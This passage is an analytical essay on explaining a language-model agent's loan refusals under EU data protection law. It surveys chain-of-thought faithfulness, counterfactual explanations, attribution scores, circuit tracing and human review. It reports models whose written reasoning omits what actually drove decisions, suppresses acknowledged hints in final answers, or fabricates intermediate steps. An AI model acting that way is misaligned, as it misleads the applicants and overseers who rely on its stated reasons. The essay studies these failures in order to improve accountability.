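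Training a model to reason did not obviously make it mention more of the influences on its decisions. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, left as many influences on its loan decisions unmentioned as a related model without that training, although the particular influences differed. Whether a model's reasoning sounds prejudiced is also not a reliable guide to its decisions. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning and bias in the output correlated at less than 0.6 in most cases.

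### Whether these decisions need written reasoning

Defenders of chain of thought can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that a model does not need written reasoning to answer an easy quiz question, so it is unsurprising that we learn little from the text. When a task is too hard to do without intermediate steps, the model has to write them down, where readers can see them. The algebra results fit this argument, as does Anthropic's workspace study, which found that multi-step reasoning depended heavily on states the model could report, while classifying the sentiment of a text did not. Karvonen and Marks themselves suggest that reasoning may be more faithful on demanding tasks than in résumé screening, where a model can easily produce a plausible rationalisation.

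A loan decision is partly such a task. With an income of €1,900 and rent of €1,100, the applicant has €800 left, and €480 after the instalment. A model that has to work this out from three months of statements may well need to write down the steps, and an error in one of them will probably carry through to the decision. The applicant could find that error in the text and object to it.

But no calculation determines whether €480 is enough for an adult and two children, or how much three moves should count against somebody. A model can go straight from the file to "refuse", and some lending agents do. The model may need the written steps to do the sum, but those steps may still omit what decided the outcome. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues make this point more generally, arguing that reasoning can be necessary for solving a task without containing all the information the model used.

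The hiring study suggests that this happens in practice. With Meta's description in the prompt, asking for reasoning removed a gap of 6 to 9 points, so writing the reasoning evidently changed some decisions. When the employer wanted only the top 10%, the gap returned and the written reasoning did not mention it.

A lender can test how much its agent's decisions depend on the written reasoning by running a few hundred files with and without it. If nearly all the decisions stay the same, the reasoning is probably unnecessary, and the lender has little ground for presenting it as the procedure. If many change, the reasoning affects the decisions, but the lender still has to look for influences that the text leaves out.

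### Reasoning the lender cannot read

All these experiments require the full reasoning, which the lender may not have. Many providers of commercial models return only a summary of it or only the final answer. A summary is a new text and can leave out parts of the reasoning. If the model wrote "three moves in a short time suggest instability", the summary might mention only the applicant's financial circumstances and credit history, and the lender would have no way to notice the omission.

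In Young's rough keyword count, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the final answer did so in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, but it could also arise because a multiple-choice question gives a model little occasion to discuss where its answer came from. Either way, a lender that receives only the answer would miss any acknowledgment that appears only in the reasoning.

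A lender that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep everything the model writes before it decides, which is a reason to prefer such a model for decisions the lender has to explain. That text may not be informative, however. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable, meaning that a reader has less opportunity to detect from it what the model is doing.

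### What an agent's log shows

Whatever the provider withholds, the lender's own software can record which tools it ran. For the refused application, its log would show that the agent fetched the bank statements, sent the salary payments to a calculator, received a result of €1,900, and then fetched the credit file. If the software writes this log as the events happen, the log is a true record of them. The lender should not let the model write it, because a model's summary of its own actions, like its other text, may be wrong.

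The log is especially useful for ruling out possible influences on the decision. If the agent never fetched the credit file, nothing that appears only in that file can have affected the decision. The log can also show that the agent used someone else's statements, or that the calculator counted a refund as salary. And it provides much of what the lenient reading of the GDPR requires, namely a truthful account of the steps and the data used in them.

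The log cannot show which of those data made the difference. It would be identical whether the agent refused because of the €1,900 or because of the addresses, since both were in the model's input by the last call. If the lender also stores the model's reasoning, the log proves that the model wrote "the instalment is too heavy" before refusing, but not that the instalment was why it refused. Similarly, the model's stated reason for calling a tool may not match how the result affects the decision. The model may write that it wants the credit file "to verify the repayment record", and the file's address history may then decide the case.

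Information that arrives through a tool may be less likely to show up in the reasoning than information in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models on questions where opinions differ, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They placed identically worded cues about which side the user would favour in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. Some cues stated the preference outright in a summary, while others were raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. Among the answers that sided with the user, they counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

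All 15 models recorded this less often when the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also did so less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling a model that somebody would monitor its reasoning did not reliably help. Instructing models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between the tool and the user's message in seven models, but in some cases only because their reasoning about the user's message became less open.

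The three changes of address also reached the invented agent as entries in a raw record that a tool returned. The parallel is imperfect, because Gema and colleagues studied how models accommodate a user's opinions, not how they weigh facts about a third person, and they scripted the tool call in advance. They used a language model to judge the reasoning, and a second judge gave noticeably higher rates but confirmed the main pattern. Still, an agent's reasoning may reveal the least about the documents the agent fetches itself, which make up most of the file in lending. The log lists those documents, so the lender knows what to vary when it reruns the case.

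## Explanations computed from a model's inputs and internals

A lender that doubts its agent's written account of a decision can compute an explanation instead of relying on that account. It can look for a change to the file that would have reversed a refusal, score how much each part of the file contributed, or trace the computation inside the model. These methods require very different kinds of access to the model.

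| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Access the lender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | The file and altered versions of it | A change that would have led to approval | Runs of the same version of the agent |
| Feature attribution | The file and many altered versions of it | A score for each part of the file | The same, with far more runs |
| Circuit tracing | One text and the model's parameters | A diagram of internal steps leading to the output | The parameters and activations |

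### The smallest change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation states which change in a person's data would have led to a different decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, is refused a loan, and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. Wachter and Mittelstadt had just argued, with Floridi, that the GDPR contains no right to explanation. They still held that view, but they and Russell thought controllers should give counterfactuals anyway, for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a human took part. A counterfactual can help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, and it can be produced without understanding the model's internals.

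Many different changes could turn a refusal into an approval, so the method looks for a small one:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the person's actual data, $x'$ an altered version, $f(x')$ the model's output for that version, and $y'$ the output the person wants. The distance $d$ keeps the changes small. Software raises $\lambda$ step by step, which makes missing the desired output more and more costly, until it finds a version that comes close enough. Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance as a starting point:

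$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation, which measures how far people's values for item $k$ typically lie from the median. Dividing by it puts euros and house moves on a common scale. Minimizing this distance also tends to change only a few items, which keeps the explanation short.

Suppose the lender extends its earlier test of the refused application and also tries a monthly income of €3,500. It gets these refusals in 100 runs of each version:

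| | Income €1,900 | Income €2,280 | Income €3,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the address changes | 90 | 88 | 30 |
| Without the address changes | 35 | 5 | 2 |

If a change counts as reversing the decision when most runs end in approval, either removing the three address changes or raising the income by €1,600 to €3,500 would reverse it. Suppose the median absolute deviation is €500 for income and one for moves. The income change then has a distance of 1,600/500, or 3.2, and the address change has a distance of 3, so the letter should mention the addresses because they have the smaller distance. If the same agent assessed the same applicant at a lender whose applicants' incomes vary more, with a deviation of €800, the income change would have a distance of 2, and the letter would mention income instead.

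Wachter and colleagues had the same issue when they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average grade for each student. With a cruder distance measure, the method gave race, which the data coded as 0 or 1, impossible values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, one student needed a previous grade average of 8.4 instead of 2.7. With the distance measure above, only exam scores and sometimes race changed.

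The network would have predicted an average result for one Black student if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam. This is good evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a fact missing from a counterfactual may still have affected the decision, because a counterfactual shows only some of the facts a decision depends on. A counterfactual about income, for example, is no evidence that the applicant's surname was irrelevant.

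In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court's remark about variations in a person's data is very close to this proposal, even though the Court rejected Wachter and Mittelstadt's view of the right itself. But the remark concerned a credit score calculated from data about one woman, whereas a language-model agent reads whole documents.

### Counterfactuals for an agent that reads documents

The original method gradually adjusts numbers in whatever direction moves the output towards the target. Text doesn't allow this, since no token lies halfway between "tenant" and "owner". The lender, or a second language model, has to propose edits and try them one by one. This is slower but requires less access to the model. An ordinary paid connection is enough, as long as the vendor still offers the version that made the decision.

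It is also unclear what counts as a small change to a document. Changing €1,900 to €9,900 alters one character, while rewording a letter without changing its meaning alters hundreds. The lender could list the facts in the file and measure how much those facts change, as it would for a table. But someone has to choose which facts to list, and they probably won't include the order of the documents.

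Because the agent makes random choices, an unqualified statement such as "You would have received the loan" is untrue. Without the address changes, 35 runs in 100 still end in refusal. A stricter lender might require 95 approvals in 100 before it calls a decision reversed. Neither removing the address changes nor raising the income to €3,500 would then be enough. The smallest sufficient change in the table would be to remove the address changes and set the income at €2,280. Since the threshold affects which explanation the applicant receives, the lender should also give the refusal rates.

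Even where distances are easy to define, there can be a very large number of explanations. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset, which had only 20 items per person. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several, chosen partly by what they can change. The applicant can't undo three house moves but, once told that they counted, could object that they have little to do with repaying a loan. A counterfactual about income is more useful to somebody who plans to apply again.

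A counterfactual may stop being true before the applicant can act on it. Bordt and colleagues compared two different models trained on the German data, using a typical person for whom both made the same prediction. Fewer than half the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other. An applicant who spends two years increasing their income could find that the vendor has replaced the model, so the lender shouldn't present a counterfactual as a promise.

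Wachter and colleagues knew that their method ignores connections between facts, so changing one can produce a file that no real applicant would have. They defended this partly because people can use counterfactuals to check their data for errors, which often affect only one item. If the credit bureau has confused the applicant with someone else, deleting the three moves produces exactly the file the agent should have received. Counterfactuals are therefore more reliable for correcting a record than for predicting the results of a change in somebody's life.

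A counterfactual can be true without describing how the decision was made. In the example, it is true that "With a monthly income of €3,500, you would probably have received the loan." But the applicant would likely conclude that income was the problem, and wouldn't learn that removing the address changes would have helped nearly as much with no increase in income. The same sentence could also be true under very different procedures. The agent might weigh income against moves, or it might treat a high salary as a sign that the applicant moves for work and stop counting the moves. Wachter and colleagues accept this limit because they wanted to avoid explaining internal logic, but a court that asks for the "procedure and principles actually applied" may want more.

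### Scoring each part of the file

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. LIME and Shapley values are two of the best-known approaches, and the refusal table is enough to show how both work.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, runs the model on many altered versions of an input and fits a simple formula to the results. For the loan, the formula could be

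$$\text{refusals}\approx a+b\cdot\text{income}+c\cdot\text{addresses}$$

where "income" is 1 if the file contains the applicant's real income and 0 if it contains €2,280, and "addresses" is 1 if the address changes are in the file and 0 if they aren't. The numbers $b$ and $c$ are the scores. LIME gives more weight to versions that are close to the original file, because it only tries to approximate the model's behaviour around this one case.

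If the four versions count equally, the best fit gives income a score of 16 and the addresses a score of 69. If the version with both changes counts for almost nothing, because it is furthest from the original, the scores fall to 2 and 55. The person running LIME decides how quickly the weight falls with distance, and no fact about the refusal determines the correct setting.

Shapley values come from the economist Lloyd Shapley's work in the 1950s on dividing the gains of a joint effort among the people who contributed. SHAP, a widely used set of methods, applies the idea to model outputs. It starts with reference values for all the factors, puts in the person's real values one at a time, and averages the change each factor makes over every possible order:

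$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all factors, and $v(S)$ is the number of refusals when the factors in $S$ have their real values and the others have reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in $S$ come before factor $i$.

The reference file, with an income of €2,280 and no address changes, gets 5 refusals. Putting in the actual address changes first adds 83 refusals, and the actual income then adds 2. In the opposite order, the income adds 30 and the address changes add 55. The Shapley value is the average across the two orders, which is 69 for the address changes and 16 for income. These values add up to 85, the difference in refusals between the reference file and the actual one.

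This division is neat and reveals an influence of income that the address changes had hidden. But an applicant who reads "income: 16" may think that raising their income to €2,280 would prevent 16 refusals in 100, when it would prevent only 2 as long as the address changes remain in the file.

The scores also depend on the reference. With a reference income of €3,500 instead of €2,280, the lender starts at 2 refusals. The addresses add 28 if they come first and 55 if they come second, so their value is 41.5. Income adds 33 if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its value is 46.5. Income is now the most important factor, without any error in the lender's arithmetic. The ranking changes because the lender is now comparing the applicant with someone who earns far more, rather than slightly more. A lender that had already blamed income in its letter would have an obvious reason to prefer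 the second reference.

Computing exact Shapley values quickly becomes impractical because each additional factor doubles the number of combinations to test. Twenty factors have over a million combinations, so testing each one 100 times would take more than 100 million runs of the agent. Treating each token as a factor would take far more, since a loan file has thousands of tokens. In practice, software estimates the values from a sample of combinations, which adds sampling error to the agent's own randomness.

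Scores for single tokens aren't much use to an applicant. A move takes up several tokens in the credit file and may appear again in the bank statements, so deleting one mention may change little, and the moves could get a low score even if they were decisive. The lender can group the tokens into facts and score those instead, but it then chooses the groups. Removing words at random also leaves damaged text unlike anything an applicant would submit. Basu and Chakraborty found that the way researchers remove words can determine whether an explanation looks faithful.

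### Letting the lender choose the explanation

A developer looking for errors in a model wants the most informative explanation available. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context and contrast it with an adversarial one, such as a bank explaining why it refused a loan. The applicant may use the explanation to challenge the bank, so the bank benefits from one that is hard to challenge.

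They argue that explanation methods give the bank many ways to act on this interest. In their view, there is no single true reason for a complicated model's decision, and every method relies on assumptions about what counts as an influence. The bank chooses the method, its settings, the reference data and often the model itself. It can therefore select an explanation that suits it without falsifying anything, and an outsider would struggle to prove that a different choice was correct.

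In one test, four explanation methods were applied to the same person and the same model, which predicted income from 12 items. One SHAP method found a strong contribution from the first item, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth item highest. In another test, two models agreed on 94% of their diabetes predictions, but their SHAP scores differed for a patient about whom they agreed. Most worryingly, on breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

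Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a company can also deliberately build a biased model whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless.

Bordt and colleagues worked with tables of data, not language models. Their conclusion probably applies at least as strongly to language models, which have more inputs and give the lender more choices about how to remove text. But the claim that no explanation is more correct than another is too broad. Methods disagree partly because they measure different things, as a footnote in the paper acknowledges. The statement "Removing the address changes lowers refusals from 90 to 35 in 100" describes what the lender changed and what happened, and anyone with access to the same agent can check it. An unexplained score of 46.5 for income can't be checked in the same way. The lender can still choose which true statements to send, so the paper's argument still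 holds against selective explanations.

They add that an examiner who can run the model should test it directly and ignore the bank's explanations. This is sensible advice for a data protection authority looking for discrimination, but the applicant can't run the model and will still need something in writing.

### Tracing the steps inside the model

Counterfactuals and attribution scores relate the file to the decision but do not show how the model got from one to the other. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe the computation itself. Attention weights are one possible source for such a description, but researchers have disagreed for years about whether these weights explain a model's behaviour, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

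Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method behind Anthropic's trace of how a model added 36 and 59. It deals with the part of each layer that transforms every token's list of numbers separately. The individual units in this part usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers train a substitute made of features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. Training reduces the quantity

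$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2+\text{a penalty for active features}$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the original output of this part of layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the substitute's version. The penalty keeps most features inactive at any one time. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, but Ameisen and colleagues report that only about a hundred are active per token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts in which it becomes active.

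They then build a special copy of the model for the text they want to study. It contains the features, the attention weights that the original model computed for this text, and correction terms for everything the features get wrong. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same kind of copy, notes that it behaves exactly like the original but only on that input. The direct influence of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is

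$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the first feature is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection between them in this text. All the influences on a feature add up to its total input, so the researchers can draw a graph from the words of the text to the output token. Even a short text can produce millions of connections. Software removes the weaker ones, which typically leaves a tenth of the points in the graph and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explained. A researcher groups similar features by hand and checks the main steps by suppressing or activating those features in the original model.

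A graph of the refused loan might lead from the address entries to features for unstable housing, or to features for identity fraud, and from there to "refuse". The graph would show which concern linked the address to the refusal, which refusal rates alone cannot show. Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku working backwards from a target answer and making up an intermediate result that would lead to it, although the written working would have looked like an ordinary calculation.

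### Where the traces fail

Lindsey and colleagues, who developed the method, give a rough estimate that it succeeded on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The substitute is also inaccurate without its corrections. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on a small 18-layer model, using passages where the model had predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The best substitute chose the same token half the time. The corrections repair the output, but they have no interpretation, and the graph doesn't show where they come from. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a garbled request to write malware, almost everything in the graph for the garbled words was a correction, so they couldn't trace the origin of the model's refusal. They thought this was because such text is unusual.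 A bank statement full of abbreviations and reference numbers might be hard to trace for the same reason.

A more basic gap is that the method takes the attention weights as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to choose the year the Second World War ended from three dates, of which (B) was correct. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature for text following "(B)" was active, but not how the model had identified 1945 as the right date, which depended on attention. The researchers found many cases in which this problem made their graphs essentially useless. A loan agent choosing between "approve" and "refuse" also relies on attention to pick out the relevant entries from a long file, so its graphs might well omit the most important step.

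The graphs normally include only active features, which is a problem if something missing from the file led to the refusal. The applicant's documents may not have activated a feature that would have favoured approval, and a researcher wouldn't see that feature unless they already suspected it and added it. For similar reasons, a graph without any feature for religion or ethnic origin is weak evidence that the model ignored them. Lindsey and colleagues similarly see a very significant likelihood that safety audits will miss the computation that matters.

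Labour is another obstacle. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. Loan files contain thousands of words, but even at three hours each, analysing 2,000 refused applications would take more than three years of full-time work.

### Progress in 2026

By late 2026, researchers had made these methods more practical but had not closed the main gaps. Barez and colleagues explain that disabling a circuit, meaning a set of connected components that produces a behaviour, should weaken the behaviour, and that running the circuit alone should reproduce it. They report that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour, and that few circuits pass both tests and are also small enough to be simple.

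Many established methods look for a circuit behind a general ability and average over many examples, but the applicant needs an explanation of one decision. The survey describes work from 2026 that extends one established method to individual prompts, including complex questions in ordinary language. But the parts of such a circuit are large components of the model, and most have no obvious meaning to a person.

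The feature-based substitutes have also improved. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four designs by how much of the input's influence on the output passes only through parts that researchers can inspect. In the best design, about 62% did so on 100 prompts, and the rest passed through at least one uninterpretable correction. A lender with a graph of this influence could describe part of the route from the file to the refusal, but couldn't rule out that the decisive influence lay outside that part.

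*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group related features with less human labour. People still do much of the interpretation. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to a small open model that handles images and text, human experts worked out the final circuits.

Barez and colleagues also criticise researchers in their field for often showing that people can understand an explanation while paying less attention to whether it matches the mechanism. They say this rewards explanations that are "persuasive rather than faithful". A computed explanation can therefore convince people without matching the mechanism, just as a model's sentence about low income can.

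### Who has access to the internals

The public tools described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) work on popular open-weight models. A lender that uses a commercial model through an API normally sends text and receives text, sometimes with token probabilities. It can use these to test counterfactuals and compute attribution scores, but it can't trace circuits without the model's parameters and activations.

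The vendor could do the tracing if its contract with the lender required it. The lender would then depend on an explanation from a company with trade secrets and an interest in how the model appears. Running an open-weight model avoids that dependence but still requires a set of features trained for that particular model. Ameisen and colleagues say training such a set can involve a significant initial cost. If the lender has adjusted the model on its own loan files, features trained for the public version may fit it less well.

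### The methods under the two legal readings

On the lenient reading of the GDPR, the lender doesn't need any of these methods, since a truthful description of its system and data is enough. Attribution scores could still improve the general notice that the lender gives before a decision. Scores averaged over many applications would be close to the aggregate weights suggested in the 2018 guidelines. They could show that address history often matters, but not whether it affected the decision about this applicant.

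On the strict reading, counterfactuals come closest to what the applicant should receive, provided the lender tests all the likely factors and doesn't send only the one it prefers. Attribution scores add little. To make them intelligible, the lender would have to explain the reference values and the groups of facts, and it would be simpler to give the refusal rates from which it calculated the scores.

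A well-tested trace could sometimes support a better explanation, such as "The system treated your moves as a possible sign of identity fraud." This describes a principle the agent applied, and from it the applicant can tell which documents to send. But the Court is very unlikely to require such a trace for every decision, and if it did, practically no lender could let a language model decide alone.

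The lender can meet the middle reading with a few sentences. It could write that it reran the application 100 times and the agent refused it 90 times, but that the agent refused only 35 times without the three address changes and 30 times with an income of €3,500. The applicant would understand this and could act on it. But the lender chose and ran the tests itself, and the applicant cannot repeat them.

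## Contesting a decision and having a human review it

Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, the refused applicant can give their own view, contest the decision and have a human at the lender intervene. The Court of Justice treated these rights as the main reason people need an explanation of an automated decision. That suggests an explanation is good enough if it lets the applicant use these rights. The sentence about low income seems to meet that standard, because it is clear and gives the applicant something to answer.

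### Answering the stated reason

The GDPR has few rules on how a review should work. The reviewer must be able to change the decision, as the 2018 guidelines require for any human involvement to count. The reviewer should also consider any new information from the applicant, but the lender does not have to reach a different result.

Suppose the applicant has a weekend job that pays €380 a month into another account, so the agent had no record of it. They send in payslips, which raise their documented income from €1,900 to €2,280. An employee adds the payslips to the file and runs the agent again. In the invented test, the agent refused 88 of 100 files with that income and the three address changes, and it refuses this one too. The second letter gives the same reason as the first.

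The applicant has given their view and contested the decision. They have not had human intervention in any useful sense, since the employee only uploaded the payslips. Their objection also addressed a factor that made almost no difference while the address changes were in the file. If those changes were a mistake, having them removed would have helped far more.

The test therefore works only if "use the rights" means making an objection that could change the result. In *A Procedural Sedative*, Metikoš (2025) distinguishes between allowing people to contest a decision in name only and enabling them to hold an organisation to account. He worries that controllers, who choose what to explain, will offer explanations that placate people. He also cites research showing that people can value taking part in a procedure even if it doesn't affect the outcome. Applicants could therefore be satisfied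 with a lender's reviews even if those reviews were useless.

### What a false reason costs

The most obvious harm is that an applicant contests the wrong reason. Collecting payslips takes an afternoon, but another applicant might respond to the same letter by working longer hours for a year, and then be refused again over the addresses.

A false reason can also hide an error in the data. Suppose the three moves belong to somebody else with the same name. The applicant has a right to see the credit file and to have the bureau correct it, but a letter about income gives them no reason to look. Even if they get a copy, they may not bother to correct three wrong addresses in a file that shows they have always paid their debts, and the bureau will then send the same error to the next lender.

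Unlawful discrimination is even harder for an applicant to notice. Suppose many applicants with three recent moves are refugees whom a local authority has moved between temporary homes. Under EU equality law, a neutral criterion that puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage can be unlawful unless the lender can justify it. A refugee who receives the letter about income would naturally compare themselves with others on low incomes, and might never ask how the lender treats other refugees.

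Language models tested in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) on average approved minority applicants less often or offered them worse terms. The paper acknowledges that lenders do not usually let a language model decide directly, and presents its experiment as an example of what could go wrong without oversight. In the hiring study discussed earlier, neither race nor gender appeared in the models' reasoning, even where they affected who got an interview.

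### A reviewer who starts again

A defender of plausible explanations can reasonably reply that the agent's reasons stop mattering once a person decides the case afresh. Suppose an underwriter reads the original documents and the new payslips. The applicant has €2,280 a month, pays €1,100 in rent and would pay €320 on the loan, which leaves €860 for one adult and two children. If the underwriter thinks this is enough and isn't bothered by the moves, she approves the loan, and the false letter has delayed the applicant by a few weeks. If she thinks it is too little, she refuses, and the lender can truthfully give that as the reason for the new decision.

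A body that hears an appeal often rehears the case and replaces the earlier decision, so faults in the first set of reasons may no longer matter. If human review works the same way, the agent's explanation only has to be clear enough to get the applicant to the underwriter.

Human review depends on applicants asking for it, and a convincing letter may discourage them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions with answers from a language model. When the answer was wrong, participants wrote a follow-up question 65% of the time if it came without an explanation, and 28% of the time if it came with one. People care much more about a refused loan than about a trivia question, so the effect on applicants could well be smaller.

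A fresh review may also miss the error in the credit file. An underwriter who distrusts people who move often may count the moves against the applicant, as the agent did. Even if she explains her reasons honestly, the applicant needed to know about the moves before she decided.

### Whether reviewers really start again

Most reviewers will know what the agent decided, and many will see the reasons it wrote. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested how such reasons affect people who have information the model lacks. In the online study, 752 participants acted as hiring managers, studying ten past decisions and then judging 40 candidates. They judged each candidate alone first, then saw the model's recommendation and decided again.

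For the first 20 candidates, participants saw ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which had the largest weight in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers told them the model did not have this rating. Some participants saw only the model's recommendation, while others also saw a short or long version of its reasoning.

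With the extra rating, participants who saw no reasoning agreed with the model in 77.3% of their final decisions, compared with 81.3% for those who saw the short version and 81.7% for those who saw the long version. The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without the reasoning, and by 16.2 and 15.0 points with it. These are modest effects in an artificial task, and participants still made good use of the extra rating. But the applicant's payslips, like the extra rating, are information that the agent lacked when it first decided, and an underwriter who reads the agent's reasons may give the payslips slightly too little weight.

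Other experiments looked specifically at wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with 25 people per group. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used logic questions from the American law school admission test, with 20 people per group. The table compares people who saw only the model's answer with people who also saw an explanation supporting it. The percentages for the engineering exam are calculated from the accuracy figures Palod and colleagues report.

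| Experiment | What people did with wrong answers | Answer only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, factual questions | Accepted them | 78% | 83% |
| Palod and colleagues, exam problems | Accepted them | 53% | 58% |
| Cohen and colleagues, logic questions | Replaced them with the right answer | 27.5% | 47.5% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that explanations create false trust, but their figures support this only weakly. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of 5 points could easily be due to chance. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and the group without explanations had the highest rate, 47.3%, because explanations led people to accept more of the right answers as well as more of the wrong ones.

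The explanations clearly helped with the logic questions, probably because a logic question contains everything needed to check the argument, so a careful reader can find the faulty step. In the same paper's experiment with visual puzzles, people who read the model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its wrong answers. This was the lowest figure for any kind of support, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

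An underwriter can do some of this checking with a loan file, for example by recalculating the average salary to catch an error in it. But the sentence "The income is too low for the instalment" contains no faulty step that would reveal the influence of the addresses. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that readers tend to accept reasoning with a step missing because they assume the step was too obvious to mention.

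Pointing the reviewer to the documents helps only if the reviewer checks them properly. Kim and colleagues found that people accepted 68% of wrong answers that came with source links but no explanation, compared with 78% of those that came with neither. But they clicked a link in only about 28% of cases.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could change their mind. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when they had been right and the model was wrong, they abandoned their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that a source supported the model's answer, compared with 2 of the 25 where they saw no such support.

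These are small numbers, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers had convincing sources. Still, the result is worrying for lenders because an agent can cite real documents to support an irrelevant reason. A reviewer who checks the bank statements will find that they show a salary of €1,900, as the agent said.

### Conditions for a real review

The experiments above mostly leave out the influence of a reviewer's employer. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes field experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. The participants were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their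 company's interests before fairness.

The EDPS also describes how Polish job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to decide how much support unemployed people received. Advisers could officially override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. An underwriter who has to justify overturning the agent's refusals, but not upholding them, has a similar reason to agree with it.

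The EDPS suggests that reviewers could record their own decision before they see the system's. This is sensible, but Chen, Gao and Liang's participants did that, and the reasoning still influenced their final answers. It would be safer for the underwriter to decide without ever seeing what the agent wrote. Even then, the applicant's objection will be about income because the letter was, so reading it will direct the underwriter's attention to income too. She should probably assess the file before reading the objection.

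The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes more practical measures, such as limits on reviewers' workload, a record of every override, and periodic tests of how reviewers decide without the system. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and does not bind lenders. But a lender that claims its reviewers decide afresh could use the last measure to test that claim, by sending them half the contested files with the agent's output and half without. If reviewers upheld 85% of refusals with the output and 60% without it, the output would be affecting their decisions.

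A human reviewer who makes a fresh decision can also decide badly. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) discusses a case in which the model favours a loan applicant but the human lender refuses the loan, possibly out of prejudice. Similarly, human review does little to help a refugee if the reviewer ignores the model's output and is prejudiced against refugees.

### Who has to prove what

An applicant who suspects that the stated reason is false has to convince the lender, a data protection authority or a court. The GDPR's accountability principle helps because it requires the lender to demonstrate that it complied. In a 2023 case about a data breach at the Bulgarian tax agency, the Court of Justice relied on that principle in holding that the controller must prove its security measures were appropriate. A court could apply similar reasoning to an explanation. The lender would then have to show why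 it believed that income caused the refusal, and the model's own statement would be weak evidence.

Despite the accountability principle, a person who claims compensation must prove that they suffered damage and that the breach caused it. If the applicant borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, they would have to show that an accurate explanation would probably have got them the first loan. The invented test results would be excellent evidence of this, but only the lender has them.

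The rules favour claimants somewhat more in cases of ethnic or sex discrimination. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, EU law requires the other side to prove that it did not discriminate. An applicant whose only evidence is a letter about income may be unable to establish such facts.

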